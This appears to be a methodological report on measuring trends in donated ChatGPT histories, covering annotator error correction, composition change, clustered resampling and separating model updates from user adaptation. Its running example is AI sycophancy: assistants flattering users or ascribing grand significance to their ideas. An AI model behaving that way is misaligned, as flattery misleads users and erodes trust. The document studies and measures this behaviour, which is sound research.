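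A label can also be unreliable even when the overall figure is good. Twenty messages were checked for "grand significance", which covers claims that the user or her ideas have historic or cosmic importance. The model applied the label to 13 of them, but the human majority confirmed only four, and no message got a yes from all three people. The reported figure of 37.5% of chatbot messages ascribing grand significance is therefore doubtful. The positive affirmation label did better, with 15 of 18 confirmed, but the sample had only five messages without affirmation, far too few to estimate specificity.

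For very rare behaviours, people can check every case a model flags. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* checked all 73 flagged submissions and found that 61 broke a ban on AI use, a precision of 84%. Recall is unknown because nobody searched the unflagged tasks for missed cases.

### How labelling errors distort a trend

Researchers can calculate the effect of labelling errors on a measured rate:

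measured rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose an annotator model has a recall of 0.78, the figure for "expressing" in the four-country study, and a specificity of 0.85. That specificity would be consistent with the study's precision if about 9% of the hand-labelled conversations were truly expressive.

| True rate | Recall | Specificity | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
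| Rises from 5% to 15% | 0.78 | 0.85 in both periods | Rises from 18.2% to 24.5% |
| Stays at 5% | 0.78 | Falls from 0.90 to 0.85 | Rises from 13.4% to 18.2% |

In the first case, flattery has tripled, but the measured rate rises by only about a third because most positive labels in the early period are false alarms, which hide much of the change. In the second case, the replies haven't changed. The measured rate rises by almost five points only because the model has become slightly worse at recognising replies without flattery. A reader who sees only the measured rates can't tell which rise reflects a change in the replies.

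Precision doesn't help much here because it depends on how common the behaviour is. In the first case, it rises from 21% to 48% even though recall and specificity stay the same. Researchers therefore need recall and specificity, since they can't apply the precision from one period to another.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978:

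true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction for annotator models, with recall and specificity estimated from human labels. In the first case above, the correction recovers the true rise, from (0.182 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.63, or about 5%, in the early period to about 15% in the late one.

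The correction works for a trend only if the researchers use the right recall and specificity for each period. Suppose that in the second case they validate the model on early replies, find a specificity of 0.90 and use it throughout. The corrected rate then rises from 5% to 12%, although the true rate stays at 5%. The correction increases the false rise from 4.8 points to 7.

The denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. A model that labels at random has a J of 0, and a perfect one has a J of 1. Errors in the assumed specificity have more effect when J is small, because the correction divides by J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines this problem in comparisons of two models' answers to test questions. For biology questions, one annotator had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In the case study, using shared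 error rates for both models could make the better model appear worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. The same could happen in a comparison of replies from 2024 and 2026 if the correction uses the same error rates for both years.

Researchers also need to measure recall in the same unit as the rate they correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that found only about a fifth of the types of fault in conversations with a commercial assistant. If the model reported faults in 10% of turns, the true rate might be 29% to 56%, but the paper presents this range as an illustration because it measured recall by type of fault, not by turn. The correction was useless where the model reported no faults, and a rate near zero from a model with low recall is almost no evidence of the true rate.

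The correction can also give impossible values for small groups. With the recall and specificity above, if 10% of the chatbot's replies to a donor in one month were labelled as flattery, the corrected rate would be −8%. Researchers should apply the correction to averages over many donors.

### Why error rates change over time

Newer replies differ in style from older ones. If the annotator model misses newer kinds of praise, its recall falls as they become more common. Its specificity can also fall if newer replies open with a warm phrase that isn't praise, such as "Happy to help with this", and the model marks them as flattering.

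The topics donors discuss also change over time. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that a correction for labelling errors goes wrong when some content is harder to label and the validation sample contains too much or too little of it. A model that labels flattery may be almost perfect on tax questions but mistake sympathy for flattery in conversations about grief. If a donor's conversations shift from tax to grief, the labelling model's average specificity falls, even though it is no worse on either topic.

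The annotator model can also change, even if its name stays the same. If a team labels its first donors in spring and the rest in autumn, a difference between the two groups may come from a change in the annotator.

Very long conversations can drop out of the data when a model labels them. GPT-4o couldn't process InVivoGPT conversations that exceeded its input limit, and some of its other answers were unreadable. Karnam and colleagues had usable labels for 137,985 of 138,231 conversations. If the 246 lost conversations averaged 200 turns, they would make up 6% of all turns in the dataset. A study that loses its longest conversations could miss a model becoming more flattering as a chat goes on, and the loss would grow if long chats became more common.

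Labelling each reply with a few earlier messages, as Moore and colleagues did, avoids most of this loss. Researchers should still report how many turns received no label in each period. Using only the start of each conversation also keeps the input short, but it leaves out everything that happens later.

### Keeping the labels comparable

The simplest protection is to label all the data with one fixed version of the annotator model. Researchers should label the replies in random order, so that a change in the service partway through affects the labels for every period about equally. If the provider withdraws the model before they finish, they should relabel everything with its replacement. An open-weight model run on the researchers' own computers can't change without their knowledge.

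A fixed annotator can still make more errors on newer replies, so people need to label a large sample from every period. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.90 to 0.85, researchers need about 680 replies without flattery from each period. Recall is even harder to estimate for a rare behaviour. If 5% of replies are flattering, a random sample of 200 contains about ten. If the annotator finds eight of them, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 44% to 97%.

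Researchers can get more real cases in a validation sample by including extra replies the model flagged. They then have to weight each reply to reflect its chance of selection, or they will overestimate recall, as the pooled figure from Moore and colleagues does. None of the validation samples in the table above is large enough to show that error rates stayed the same over three years.

Human annotators and the annotating model should both label replies without knowing their dates. Someone who expects ChatGPT to have become more flattering may read a borderline reply from 2026 as praise and a similar one from 2024 as politeness. Researchers should also hide the label showing which model wrote each reply, which *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* included in its prompts. This was probably harmless in a study of survey tasks, but in a study of drift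 it could lead the annotator to treat replies from different models differently. Blinding is never complete, because an annotator may recognise a model's style.

Measuring agreement with users' false claims takes an extra step, because whether a claim was true can depend on the date. If a bookkeeper made a claim about tax, for example, one annotator can check it against the rules of the time. A second annotator, who doesn't know the date, can then judge whether the reply agreed with the claim.

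Labelling the same conversations with a second vendor's model helps test whether a trend depends on the annotator. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge using an OpenAI model to label conversations with an OpenAI product. Such a model might label its own family's habitual phrases as neutral. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rate the same 838 conversations on eight items, without telling them that they were rating an AI. If labels from different vendors' models show the same trend, it is less likely to come from a quirk of one model. The models may still share mistakes, so their agreement can't replace human labels.

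### How one heavy user can dominate an average

Suppose a study has ten donors. Nine each receive 100 replies in 2024 and 100 in 2026, and 10% of their replies are flattering in both years. The tenth receives 100 replies in 2024 and 2,100 in 2026, and 40% of hers are flattering in both years.

| Average | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply counts equally | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 930 of 3,000 (31%) |
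| Every donor counts equally | 13% | 13% |

The average rate of flattery per reply can more than double without any donor's replies becoming more flattering, if one donor's share of the replies changes. This is composition change. To avoid it, researchers calculate each donor's rate and then average the rates.

Real archives can be almost as uneven. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues supplied 31% of all the messages. The paper reports sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages in one place and more than 70% in another, where it averages across participants. The averaging may account for the difference, though the paper doesn't explain it.

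Counting every donor equally also has a drawback, because a monthly rate based on two replies, which can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, counts as much as one based on 2,000. For one of their monthly series, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore included only people with more than 30 conversations in that month. This makes each rate steadier but skews the sample towards heavy users, so researchers should check whether a lower minimum changes the result. The average per reply is still useful for other questions, such as how much flattery the assistant produced in total.

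### Resampling whole donors

Replies to the same person resemble each other, so 2,100 replies to one donor contain much less information about users in general than one reply to each of 2,100 people. Standard formulas assume that replies are independent, so they give intervals that are too narrow. In the example, applying them to the 3,000 replies from 2026 gives a 95% interval of about 29% to 33% for the average per reply.

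A user-clustered bootstrap gives a fairer interval. The computer draws ten donors at random from the ten in the study, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the replies of each donor it draws, calculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. The heavy user is missing from about 35% of the samples, where the average is 10%. In some samples she appears three times, which raises the average to 37%. The interval therefore runs from 10% to 37%, which shows that the average depends almost entirely on whether the study happened to recruit her.

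The same method made a large difference in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, and a few workers made most of those. Resampling whole workers gave an interval of 0.72% to 1.32%. Treating the submissions as independent would have made the interval about 13 times narrower.

Treating related turns as independent can also produce false findings. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) analysed 66 measures of turns in 202 conversations. Of the associations that looked significant when turns were treated as independent, 42% were no longer significant after a correction for the links between turns in the same conversation. That percentage may not apply elsewhere, because the conversations came from only five people. The correction grouped turns by conversation, but a donation study should group them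 by donor, because one person's conversations are related too.

To measure change, researchers should resample whole donors, keeping each donor's early and late replies together, and calculate the difference between periods in each resample. The interval should also reflect uncertainty about the annotator's errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this in a study of peer reviews by resampling whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new plausible values for recall and specificity and applying the Rogan-Gladen correction. A donation study would resample donors instead of papers and use separate recall and specificity values for each period. With only ten or twenty donors, even these intervals are unreliable, because every resample draws on the same few people.

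## Measuring change in the same users over time

A trend in chatbot histories may mean that people's conversations changed, or only that the mix of people did. Researchers need to know which before they look for a cause, because a model update can't explain a change that no user experienced. Donated archives can settle this, but some of the best-known trends from donated data are averages over a changing group of people.

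### How an average can rise when nobody changes

Giving every donor equal weight stops a few heavy users from dominating an average, but the average can still shift when the mix of users changes. Suppose 120 people donate their histories, and a researcher measures the share of each person's conversations that are expressive, meaning that the person mainly shares feelings or reflections. Those who start in 2023 mostly want help with code, while later starters talk more about their lives. The average expressive share rises as the later starters join, even though each person's own share stays the same.

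| Started in | People | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2024 | 40 | – | 15% | 15% |
| 2025 | 60 | – | – | 25% |
| Average of everyone active | | 5% | 11.7% | 18.3% |

The average more than triples, from 5% to 18.3%. It would follow the same path if all 120 people had started in 2023 and each had shown that same increase, so the two cases look the same on a graph of the average.

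Researchers can split the change between two periods into three parts:

change in average = (S₂ − S₁) + n(N − S₂) − l(L − S₁)

S₁ and S₂ are the early and late averages for people active in both periods. N is the late average for newcomers, a share n of the late group. L is the early average for people who left, a share l of the early group. From 2024 to 2025 in the table, S₁ and S₂ are both 11.7%, N is 25%, nobody leaves, and half of the late group is new. The overall average therefore rises by 0.5 × (25 − 11.7), or 6.7 percentage points, all of it due to newcomers.

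Each donor's history also ends on the day they export it. In a study that recruits from July to January, someone who donates in July can't appear in the October average, even if she still uses ChatGPT every day.

### InVivoGPT's trends

The 300 InVivoGPT donors supplied 825,672 turns. Karnam and colleagues analysed trends only in the roughly 756,000 turns from January 2023 to October 2025, because too few donors were active in the other months. GPT-4o labelled each turn by the role the user gave ChatGPT: advisor, assistant or companion (social and empathetic exchanges). It also described the topic of each conversation, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into 40 broad topics.

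| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Topic diversity per donor | About 1.0 in May 2024 | 1.7 by mid-2025 |
| Donors with at least one companion turn in the month | About 40% in May 2024 | Nearly 70% by mid-2025 |
| Companion turns, averaged across donors | 5.7% in May 2024 | 9.1% by mid-2025 |
| Donors who disclosed personal data | 60–70% early in the data | Over 90% after GPT-4o's release |
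| Diversity of personal data disclosed per donor | About 1.2 in 2023 | 1.8 at the end |
| Conversations in which the user followed a suggestion from ChatGPT | About 11% before GPT-4o's release | Almost 50% afterwards |

None of these results show how individual users changed over time. Karnam and colleagues describe the topic analysis as being "at the user level", but by this they mean that they scored each donor and then averaged the scores. They don't report how the same donors scored at two dates.

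The group of donors probably changed a lot over time. A history of average length, 714 days, began between about August 2023 and early 2024, depending on when the donor exported it. Many of the donors included in the 2025 figures are therefore missing from the early ones.

Newcomers alone could explain some of the trends only if they were very different from other donors. If a third of the donors active in mid-2025 had joined since May 2024, and everyone else still used ChatGPT as a companion in 5.7% of turns, the newcomers would have to average about 16% to bring the overall figure to 9.1%. Such a big gap is possible because companion use seems to be concentrated in a minority. Companion turns made up 14.2% of all turns in the dataset, well above the average donor's share at either date, so people with many turns must have used ChatGPT this way for a larger share of their turns.

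Karnam and colleagues also compared the topics of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The share of conversations about health was 33% larger with GPT-4o and the share about mental health was 19% larger, while the share about programming was 52% smaller. They conclude that participants were evolving along with the system. But if programmers adopted ChatGPT earlier than other people, the topics would shift in the same direction even if no individual user's topics changed.

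### When the same people simply chat more

Some of these measures can also rise when donors chat more, even if the content of their chats stays the same. If 5.7% of a person's turns are companion turns and they occur independently, the chance of at least one in a month is 44% with 10 turns and 69% with 20. Doubling everyone's activity could therefore reproduce the reported rise in the share of donors with any companion turn, from about 40% to nearly 70%. The share of donors who disclosed anything personal has the same problem. The average share of companion turns doesn't, so its smaller rise is better evidence.

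Measured topic diversity also depends on how many conversations a person has. The measure used here is Shannon diversity, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of a person's conversations on each topic. It is 0 for someone with one topic and 1.6 for someone who divides her conversations equally among five. A person with ten equally likely topics would score about 0.96 on average in a month with three conversations, but about 1.77 in a month with ten. This increase is close to the reported rise, although her interests haven't changed. Karnam and colleagues describe no adjustment for the number of conversations. Researchers can remove this effect by sampling the same number of conversations from each donor in each month before calculating the score.

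The unit for the followed-suggestions figure is also unclear. A user follows a suggestion if ChatGPT ends its reply by offering a next step or asking for information, and her next message accepts the offer or supplies the information. The text describes the rise from 11% to almost 50% as a share of conversations, but the graph it cites plots turns. Conversations are the more likely unit. Over the whole period, users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns and ignored one in 24.6%, and ChatGPT made none in the other 57.1%. If most turns had no suggestion throughout the period, as the text seems to mean, users could hardly have followed suggestions in almost half of all turns.

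Other evidence makes it plausible that individuals disclose more over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that people felt closer to a chatbot and volunteered more information over repeated sessions, but it doesn't claim that one caused the other. InVivoGPT's rise in disclosure may partly reflect individuals disclosing more, but its monthly averages can't show how much.

### The same donors at two dates

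Among the 1,252 donors, the overall share of expressive conversations rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in each of the four countries. To test whether individuals had changed, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella selected the 530 donors with at least 30 conversations over at least 12 months. These donors supplied 78% of the classified conversations.

The researchers compared each person's first three active months with their last three. If the bookkeeper had 2 expressive conversations out of 40 in the first period and 9 out of 50 in the last, her share would have risen by 13 points, from 5% to 18%. The researchers calculated this difference for 449 people, whose two periods were a median of 20 months apart.

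Expressive use rose by an average of 13.7 points (95% interval 12.0 to 15.3, estimated by resampling whole users). It rose by 16.2 points in Brazil, 15.7 in India, 10.5 in Nigeria and 9.6 in Pakistan. The share of conversations in which users mainly asked for information fell by 10.6 points, and the share in which they asked ChatGPT to do a task fell by 3.0.

A change in the mix of users can't produce this result, because the calculation includes the same people at both dates. An expressive newcomer raises the monthly average as soon as she arrives, but she affects the average difference only if she changes. The rise within individuals is also about as large as the overall rise, so newcomers need not have contributed much.

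Expressive use rose for 81% of the 449 people, so the average increase doesn't come from a few extreme cases. The natural benchmark is 50%, but it can be higher when early periods contain few conversations. If someone's underlying rate of expressive conversations stays at 10%, she has a 59% chance of having none among her first five. If that happens and her last period contains 50 conversations, her share will almost certainly appear to rise. But 81% is high even against a benchmark of about 60%.

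### Comparing people who started at different times

The researchers also grouped the 530 donors into cohorts by the year of their first conversation and plotted each cohort's expressive share by calendar quarter. If newcomers had caused the rise, each cohort's line would be roughly flat, with later cohorts' lines higher, as in the table of 120 people. If people had changed, each cohort's line would rise.

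The lines for people who began in 2022–23 and in 2024 rose together. Over the eight quarters in which both groups appear, the lines had a correlation of 0.98 and an average gap of 2.7 points. The small gap is stronger evidence than the correlation, because any two lines that rise steadily have a correlation close to 1, even if one goes from 5% to 8% and the other from 5% to 30%.

Lines that overlap when plotted by calendar date suggest that the change depended more on the date than on how long each person had used ChatGPT. The overlap doesn't identify the cause, because the same months brought new models, new features and new habits that people may have learned from one another.

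These tests rule out composition change only among the donors they include. People who started much after the beginning of 2025 could not have had 12 months of history when they donated, so the tests provide little evidence about the newest users. They also exclude people who tried ChatGPT briefly and stopped. The 13.7-point figure could be too high or too low if the annotator model's errors changed between the early and late periods.

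The paper also has a monthly graph, labelled "within-user", covering December 2024 to November 2025. Each month's figure includes only people who were active enough that month, so someone can be in the March figure and not in the April one. Despite its label, the graph doesn't follow a fixed group, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of first and last months.

These results are about what people wrote. To study how the assistant's behaviour changes over time, researchers can apply the same two tests to its replies, for instance by comparing the share of flattering replies in each donor's early and late months.

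### Bing Copilot users changed little

Using Microsoft's logs, Hicke and Tomlinson reached almost the opposite conclusion. To find people who were probably new, they excluded anyone who had used Bing Copilot between January and March 2024, then followed users from April to September. They drew about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and another group with 50 or more, because a random sample would have been mostly people who used the assistant on only a few days. The sample contained 812,650 conversations.

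The researchers divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Separately, they sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day of the study to measure the whole population.

| Measure | Whole population | Individual users |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of messages, measured by sentence length | About 1.5 times as high at the end | Up 6–10% |
| Messages per conversation | About 1.5 times as many at the end | Down slightly among people active on 11–25 days |
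| Simple factual lookups | Down from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations | Few consistent changes in the kinds of task |

The number of messages per conversation rose in the population as a whole but fell for some individuals. A researcher who saw only the population figures might have concluded that people were learning to hold longer conversations.

To check whether newcomers caused the population trends, Hicke and Tomlinson grouped people active on one to four days by start date. People who started later differed from those who started earlier in the same direction as the population had changed. This test covers a different group of people from the comparison of first and last quarters, which excluded anyone active on fewer than four days. The check is still reasonable because people who use the assistant only briefly make up much of the population.

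*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar pattern on a platform where people practise a skill. The study followed 1,712 users who were active both before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Their practice didn't shift towards the pattern associated with AI prompts, but people who joined after AI became widely available practised differently from those who had joined earlier.

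### Why the two studies may disagree

The Bing Copilot study doesn't contradict the four-country study as directly as it may seem to. Several differences could explain why one group changed and the other didn't:

- **Time.** Even for someone who used Bing Copilot throughout the six months, the midpoints of the first and last quarters were only about four and a half months apart. If expressive use among the four-country donors rose at a steady rate, it would have risen by only about 3 points in that time.
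- **Behaviour.** Hicke and Tomlinson measured tasks, subjects and message length. Someone can keep asking about health in messages of the same length and start to describe her own fears.
- **Product.** Bing Copilot was closely tied to a search engine, and most of its early conversations were simple lookups. ChatGPT gave people more reasons to talk about themselves.
- **People.** Donors in the four-country test had used ChatGPT for at least a year. Many Bing Copilot users hardly returned. But people active on 26 or more days also changed little, so light use can't be the whole explanation.

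The two kinds of study also differ in user turnover. If most people use a service for only a few days, newcomers dominate its monthly averages. Donation studies select people with long histories, so the mix of users should usually change less in donated data, though it will still change somewhat.

The evidence on variety of use conflicts more directly. Bing Copilot users tried 10 to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject in their last quarter than in their first, while InVivoGPT's average topic diversity rose. Only the Bing result follows individuals, so the InVivoGPT trend is weak evidence that people broaden their use over time. The results also cover different products and periods, so ChatGPT users may still have broadened their use.

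An average of individual changes can also hide movement in both directions. If half of the users write longer messages and half write shorter ones, the average change can be zero even though everyone has changed. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge this possibility. They also cite a study of WildChat in which people's ways of expressing requests formed within their first three to five conversations. Comparing users' first and last quarters, or first and last months, would probably miss much of that early change.

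### What predicted students' later use

Ammari and colleagues used the histories of 36 students to test whether events in one week predicted a student's ChatGPT use in the next. They counted 42 kinds of message for each student and week and put the counts into a linear regression. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor. Holding the other predictors constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in apologies was associated with about 31 more interactions the following week, and a one-standard-deviation increase in questions that applied a theory was associated with about 18 more. Frustration and repeated rewording of prompts were associated with less use.

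The result concerns how much students used ChatGPT, not changes in what they asked or how it replied. It also may not describe change within students, because someone who always uses ChatGPT heavily will tend to receive more apologies every week and send more messages the following week. The paper describes no adjustment for each student's usual level of use. Subtracting each student's own averages from the weekly figures would better test whether students used ChatGPT more after a week with more apologies than was usual for them.

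Ammari and colleagues used a second model to examine how long students kept using ChatGPT. They counted all 36 students as having stopped at the end of their records, but every record ended because the student donated it. They acknowledge that anyone who continued afterwards would still count as having stopped. A standard survival analysis would treat such a record as censored, meaning that the person was still active when observation ended. The model also had 23 predictors for only 36 people, so its estimates are likely to be unstable. With these problems, it can't show which experiences made students give up ChatGPT.

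### What a study should report

A study that claims people's conversations changed should report at least three things:

- **Active users per month.** The count should include how many people are new that month and how many have dropped out because their export has ended. The median number of conversations per active person shows whether a change in activity could have affected the result.
- **Within-user differences.** Researchers should define the early and late periods and give the average difference, its interval from resampling whole donors, and the share of people who rose. They should also report how many people they excluded because their histories were too short.
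- **Cohort plots.** Each line should cover people who started in the same period and run along the calendar. The number of people behind each point matters, because a line based on eight donors can jump when one of them goes on holiday.

Together these usually show whether composition change is responsible.

| Overall average | Within-user difference | Cohort lines | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
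| Rises | Near zero | Flat, with later cohorts higher | Different people entered the data |
| Rises | About as large as the overall rise | Rise and overlap | The same people's conversations changed |
| Rises | Smaller than the overall rise | Rise, with later cohorts higher | Both |
| Flat | Positive | Rise, with later cohorts lower | Newcomers hide a change |

The last case is easy to miss because researchers who see a flat average have little reason to look further. If an update made ChatGPT more flattering in the same months that many people with purely technical questions joined, the average could stay level even though every existing user received more flattery.

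## Separating model updates from user adaptation

Even when a study follows the same donors throughout, a rise in flattery can come from the provider changing the model or from the donors changing how they use it. If the rise is slow and steady, researchers can't work out how much each contributed using statistics alone. They have a better chance when the change is abrupt and happens on a known date.

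### Calendar date and tenure

One equation holds for every donor:

calendar date = date of first use + tenure

The date of first use never changes, so each month adds a month to both the calendar date and the donor's tenure. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much flattery changes each year because of the model, and how much because of the donor's growing experience. An obvious regression is:

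flattery = b + m × date + u × tenure + error

Here b is the donor's own baseline, m is the model trend and u is the learning trend. Replacing tenure with the date minus the date of first use gives:

flattery = (b − u × first use) + (m + u) × date + error

The first bracketed term is constant for each donor, so a separate baseline for each donor absorbs it, and the researcher can estimate only the sum m + u. Suppose donor A started in January 2023 and donor B a year later.

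| Flattery in January | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 10% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| Donor B | – | 12% | 16% | 20% |

Two opposite explanations fit these figures exactly. The trends are in percentage points a year, and the date counts years from January 2023.

| Explanation | Model trend | Learning trend | A's baseline | B's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model became more flattering, and users learned to get less flattery | +6 | −2 | 10% | 6% |
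| The model became less flattering, and users' new habits drew more flattery | −2 | +6 | 10% | 14% |

More replies from the same donors, or more donors, would not help, because the explanations assume different baselines for B and nobody can observe that baseline separately.

A researcher can get a single answer by assuming that both donors have the same baseline. In January 2024, A has a year more experience than B and sees 2 points more flattery, so the learning trend is +2 and the model trend is also +2. But B may be a different kind of user from A, just as later newcomers to Bing Copilot differed from earlier ones.

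Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the lines for different cohorts overlap. This suggests that tenure has little effect only under a similar assumption, that people who started in different years would otherwise have behaved alike. The lines could also overlap if learning raised expressive use among earlier starters by about as much as different interests raised it among later starters.

### What steps and bends can show

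In the example, a researcher can move 8 points a year from the model trend to the learning trend without changing the fit. But if flattery jumps by ten points in nearly every archive in the same week, gradual learning can't explain it, because by then some donors have used ChatGPT for a month and others for two years.

A change in slope is also informative. If flattery rises by 2 points a year until May 2024 and by 6 points a year afterwards, researchers can estimate the extra 4 points a year, but they still can't divide the original 2 between model updates and user adaptation.

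A change in replies that appears on the same date across donors suggests a model update only if the donors started at different times, their learning did not suddenly speed up on that date, and nothing else that affects replies changed then. If they had all started in the same week, a change that comes in the eighth month of use would appear at about the same time for everyone, just as a change caused by an update would.

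Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, looked for bends in 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum. For each topic, they fitted a line that could change slope only on the dates of twelve major model releases:

share of posts = b₀ + Σ gⱼ × max(0, t − τⱼ)

The date of release j is τⱼ, and gⱼ is the change in slope after it. The fit was repeated on 100 random resamples of the posts, and any change in slope that appeared in at least half of them was kept. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT and about using it for mental health support began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024.

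This method can't show that releases matter more than other dates, because it lets the trend bend only at releases. With twelve evenly spaced releases in 1,034 days, no day would be more than about six weeks from a release, so a bend with another cause would usually fall near one. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that causal claims would require a fuller analysis and strong assumptions. Their data also reflect what people thought worth posting. Researchers with donated archives could fit the same equation to the assistant's replies.

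### When ChatGPT's default model changed

GPT-3.5 was the main default model until GPT-4o replaced it on 13 May 2024. According to Wu, GPT-4o then remained the default for 451 days. The table below combines Wu's dates with OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and *ChatGPT release notes*. An undated OpenAI notice confirms that GPT-5.1 became the default, and TechInformed's *OpenAI makes GPT-5.3 the new ChatGPT default* does the same for GPT-5.3. The GPT-5.5 entry relies on a brief article, CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*.

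| Default from | Model | Announced changes under the same name |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | Five major updates in the first year |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 October 2025: new responses to distress |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 | None listed |
| By January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 22 January: more conversational; 10 February: more measured |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 | 16 March: fewer teasers such as "If you want…" |
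| By early May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 28 May: easier to read, fewer long or bulleted replies |
| 7–8 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol (paid plans), GPT-6 Luna (Free and Go) | None listed by 30 October |

In January 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.2's system prompt to make the model more conversational, then updated the model less than three weeks later to make its tone more measured. An average over all replies labelled GPT-5.2 would combine both versions.

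A model release can also change other parts of the product. GPT-6 arrived with an interface that adds diagrams and calculators to replies. If replies contained less praise from 7 October, the new model might be less flattering, or the diagrams and calculators might leave less room for praise.

### A narrow window around 7 August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from the menu for most users. Because users didn't choose the date, researchers can compare the replies each donor received in the week before with those from the week after. The midpoints of the two weeks are seven days apart, so if users' learning changed the results by 6 points a year, it would add just over 0.1 points to the difference.

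This comparison assumes that people made similar requests in both weeks and that only the model changed. The launch probably violated both assumptions. People often test a new model with unusual questions, and GPT-5 came with automatic routing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the routing had failed for part of the first day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The rollout was also slower than planned.

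Altman also announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. A researcher who kept only replies labelled GPT-5 after 7 August would therefore lose many of the replies to people who disliked GPT-5. Keeping every reply avoids this selection but makes the measured effect of GPT-5 smaller, since some later replies came from GPT-4o. Free users are a better group to study because Altman's offer didn't include them.

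To check the assumptions, researchers can look for a jump in the users' own messages, such as more test questions or complaints about the new model. They can also leave out the first three days after the launch. If the sudden change in flattery then becomes much smaller, disruption at the time probably caused much of it.

Some organisations switched later and could serve as a comparison group. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* reports that Enterprise and Edu accounts could use the older models for another 60 days. The donors would have to come from universities that allow exports, though, and many students are on holiday in August. March 2026 may be a better time, because GPT-5.3 was initially off by default in Edu accounts and many universities were teaching.

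### New and experienced users across the same date

People probably learn fastest when they first use an assistant, whereas a model update reaches new and experienced users at about the same time. Suppose flattery changes as follows around an update:

| Group | Change in the month before | Change in the month after |
|---|---|---|
| In their first three months of use | +1 point | +6 points |
| More than a year of use | 0 points | +5 points |

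Both groups gain 5 points after the update, and newcomers gain 1 further point, as they did the month before. Most likely, the update added 5 points and newcomers' learning added 1 point a month.

The calculation assumes that the update affects both groups equally and that newcomers continue to learn at the same rate. It can fail if the groups ask for different things. For example, an update that makes ChatGPT warmer only in personal conversations will have a larger effect on the group that has more of them. If the change at the update differs between the groups overall but is the same for similar requests, the difference comes from the mix of requests. Researchers should also assign people to groups before the update, because a publicised launch attracts new users.

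### Two models in the same week

After GPT-5's launch, some users could turn on a setting that let them choose older models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can enable a setting to continue accessing legacy models*. A donor who used GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the same week had almost the same chatbot experience and stored memories when she used each. Comparing the two models' replies therefore removes most of the effect of how long she had been using ChatGPT.

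Comparing two models within one user's history works only if the user's choice of model had nothing to do with the request. If a bookkeeper uses GPT-5 for invoices and GPT-4o to talk about her sister, GPT-4o will look more flattering even if both models would have answered each question the same way. Usage limits can also bias the comparison. According to OpenAI's notes from March 2026, a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, replaces GPT-5.4 Thinking when paying users reach their limit, so it may answer mostly at the end of long sessions.

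Researchers can detect this problem by comparing the messages that the donor sent to each model. If the messages differ in topic or length, the donor did not choose between the models at random. Researchers should also use only the first reply in each conversation, because a model that takes over an existing chat can imitate the earlier replies. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models, so many chats from that period contain replies from both GPT-5.1 and a newer model.

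### Matching replies by the user's message

Researchers can also pair similar messages that a donor sent before and after an update, and compare only the replies to those. They can find candidate pairs with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, then keep only pairs with a similar length and the same kind of attachment. If the bookkeeper asked how to chase an unpaid invoice in both 2024 and 2026, the shift in her interests from tax to family can't explain a difference between those two replies.

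Matching assumes that any remaining differences between the requests don't affect the replies. Two messages that read "Is this too harsh?" might refer to very different emails or be sent under different custom instructions. If the measured difference in replies shrinks steadily as the researchers require closer matches, differences between the requests probably caused part of it.

Messages from the middle of a conversation are poor candidates for matching because the assistant has already influenced them. If a newer model encourages a user to talk about her feelings, her fifth message will be more personal. Matching it with an equally personal message from before the update removes part of the update's effect from the comparison. Opening messages avoid most of this problem, although earlier conversations may still have influenced them.

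### Placebo dates

In a placebo test, researchers repeat an analysis on dates with no known update. Suppose they measure the change in flattery around an update on 7 August 2025 and around 40 ordinary dates. If 7 August were no different from the rest, it would have a 1 in 41 chance of showing the largest change. If ten of the ordinary dates show changes just as large, the result for 7 August is weak evidence that the update had an effect.

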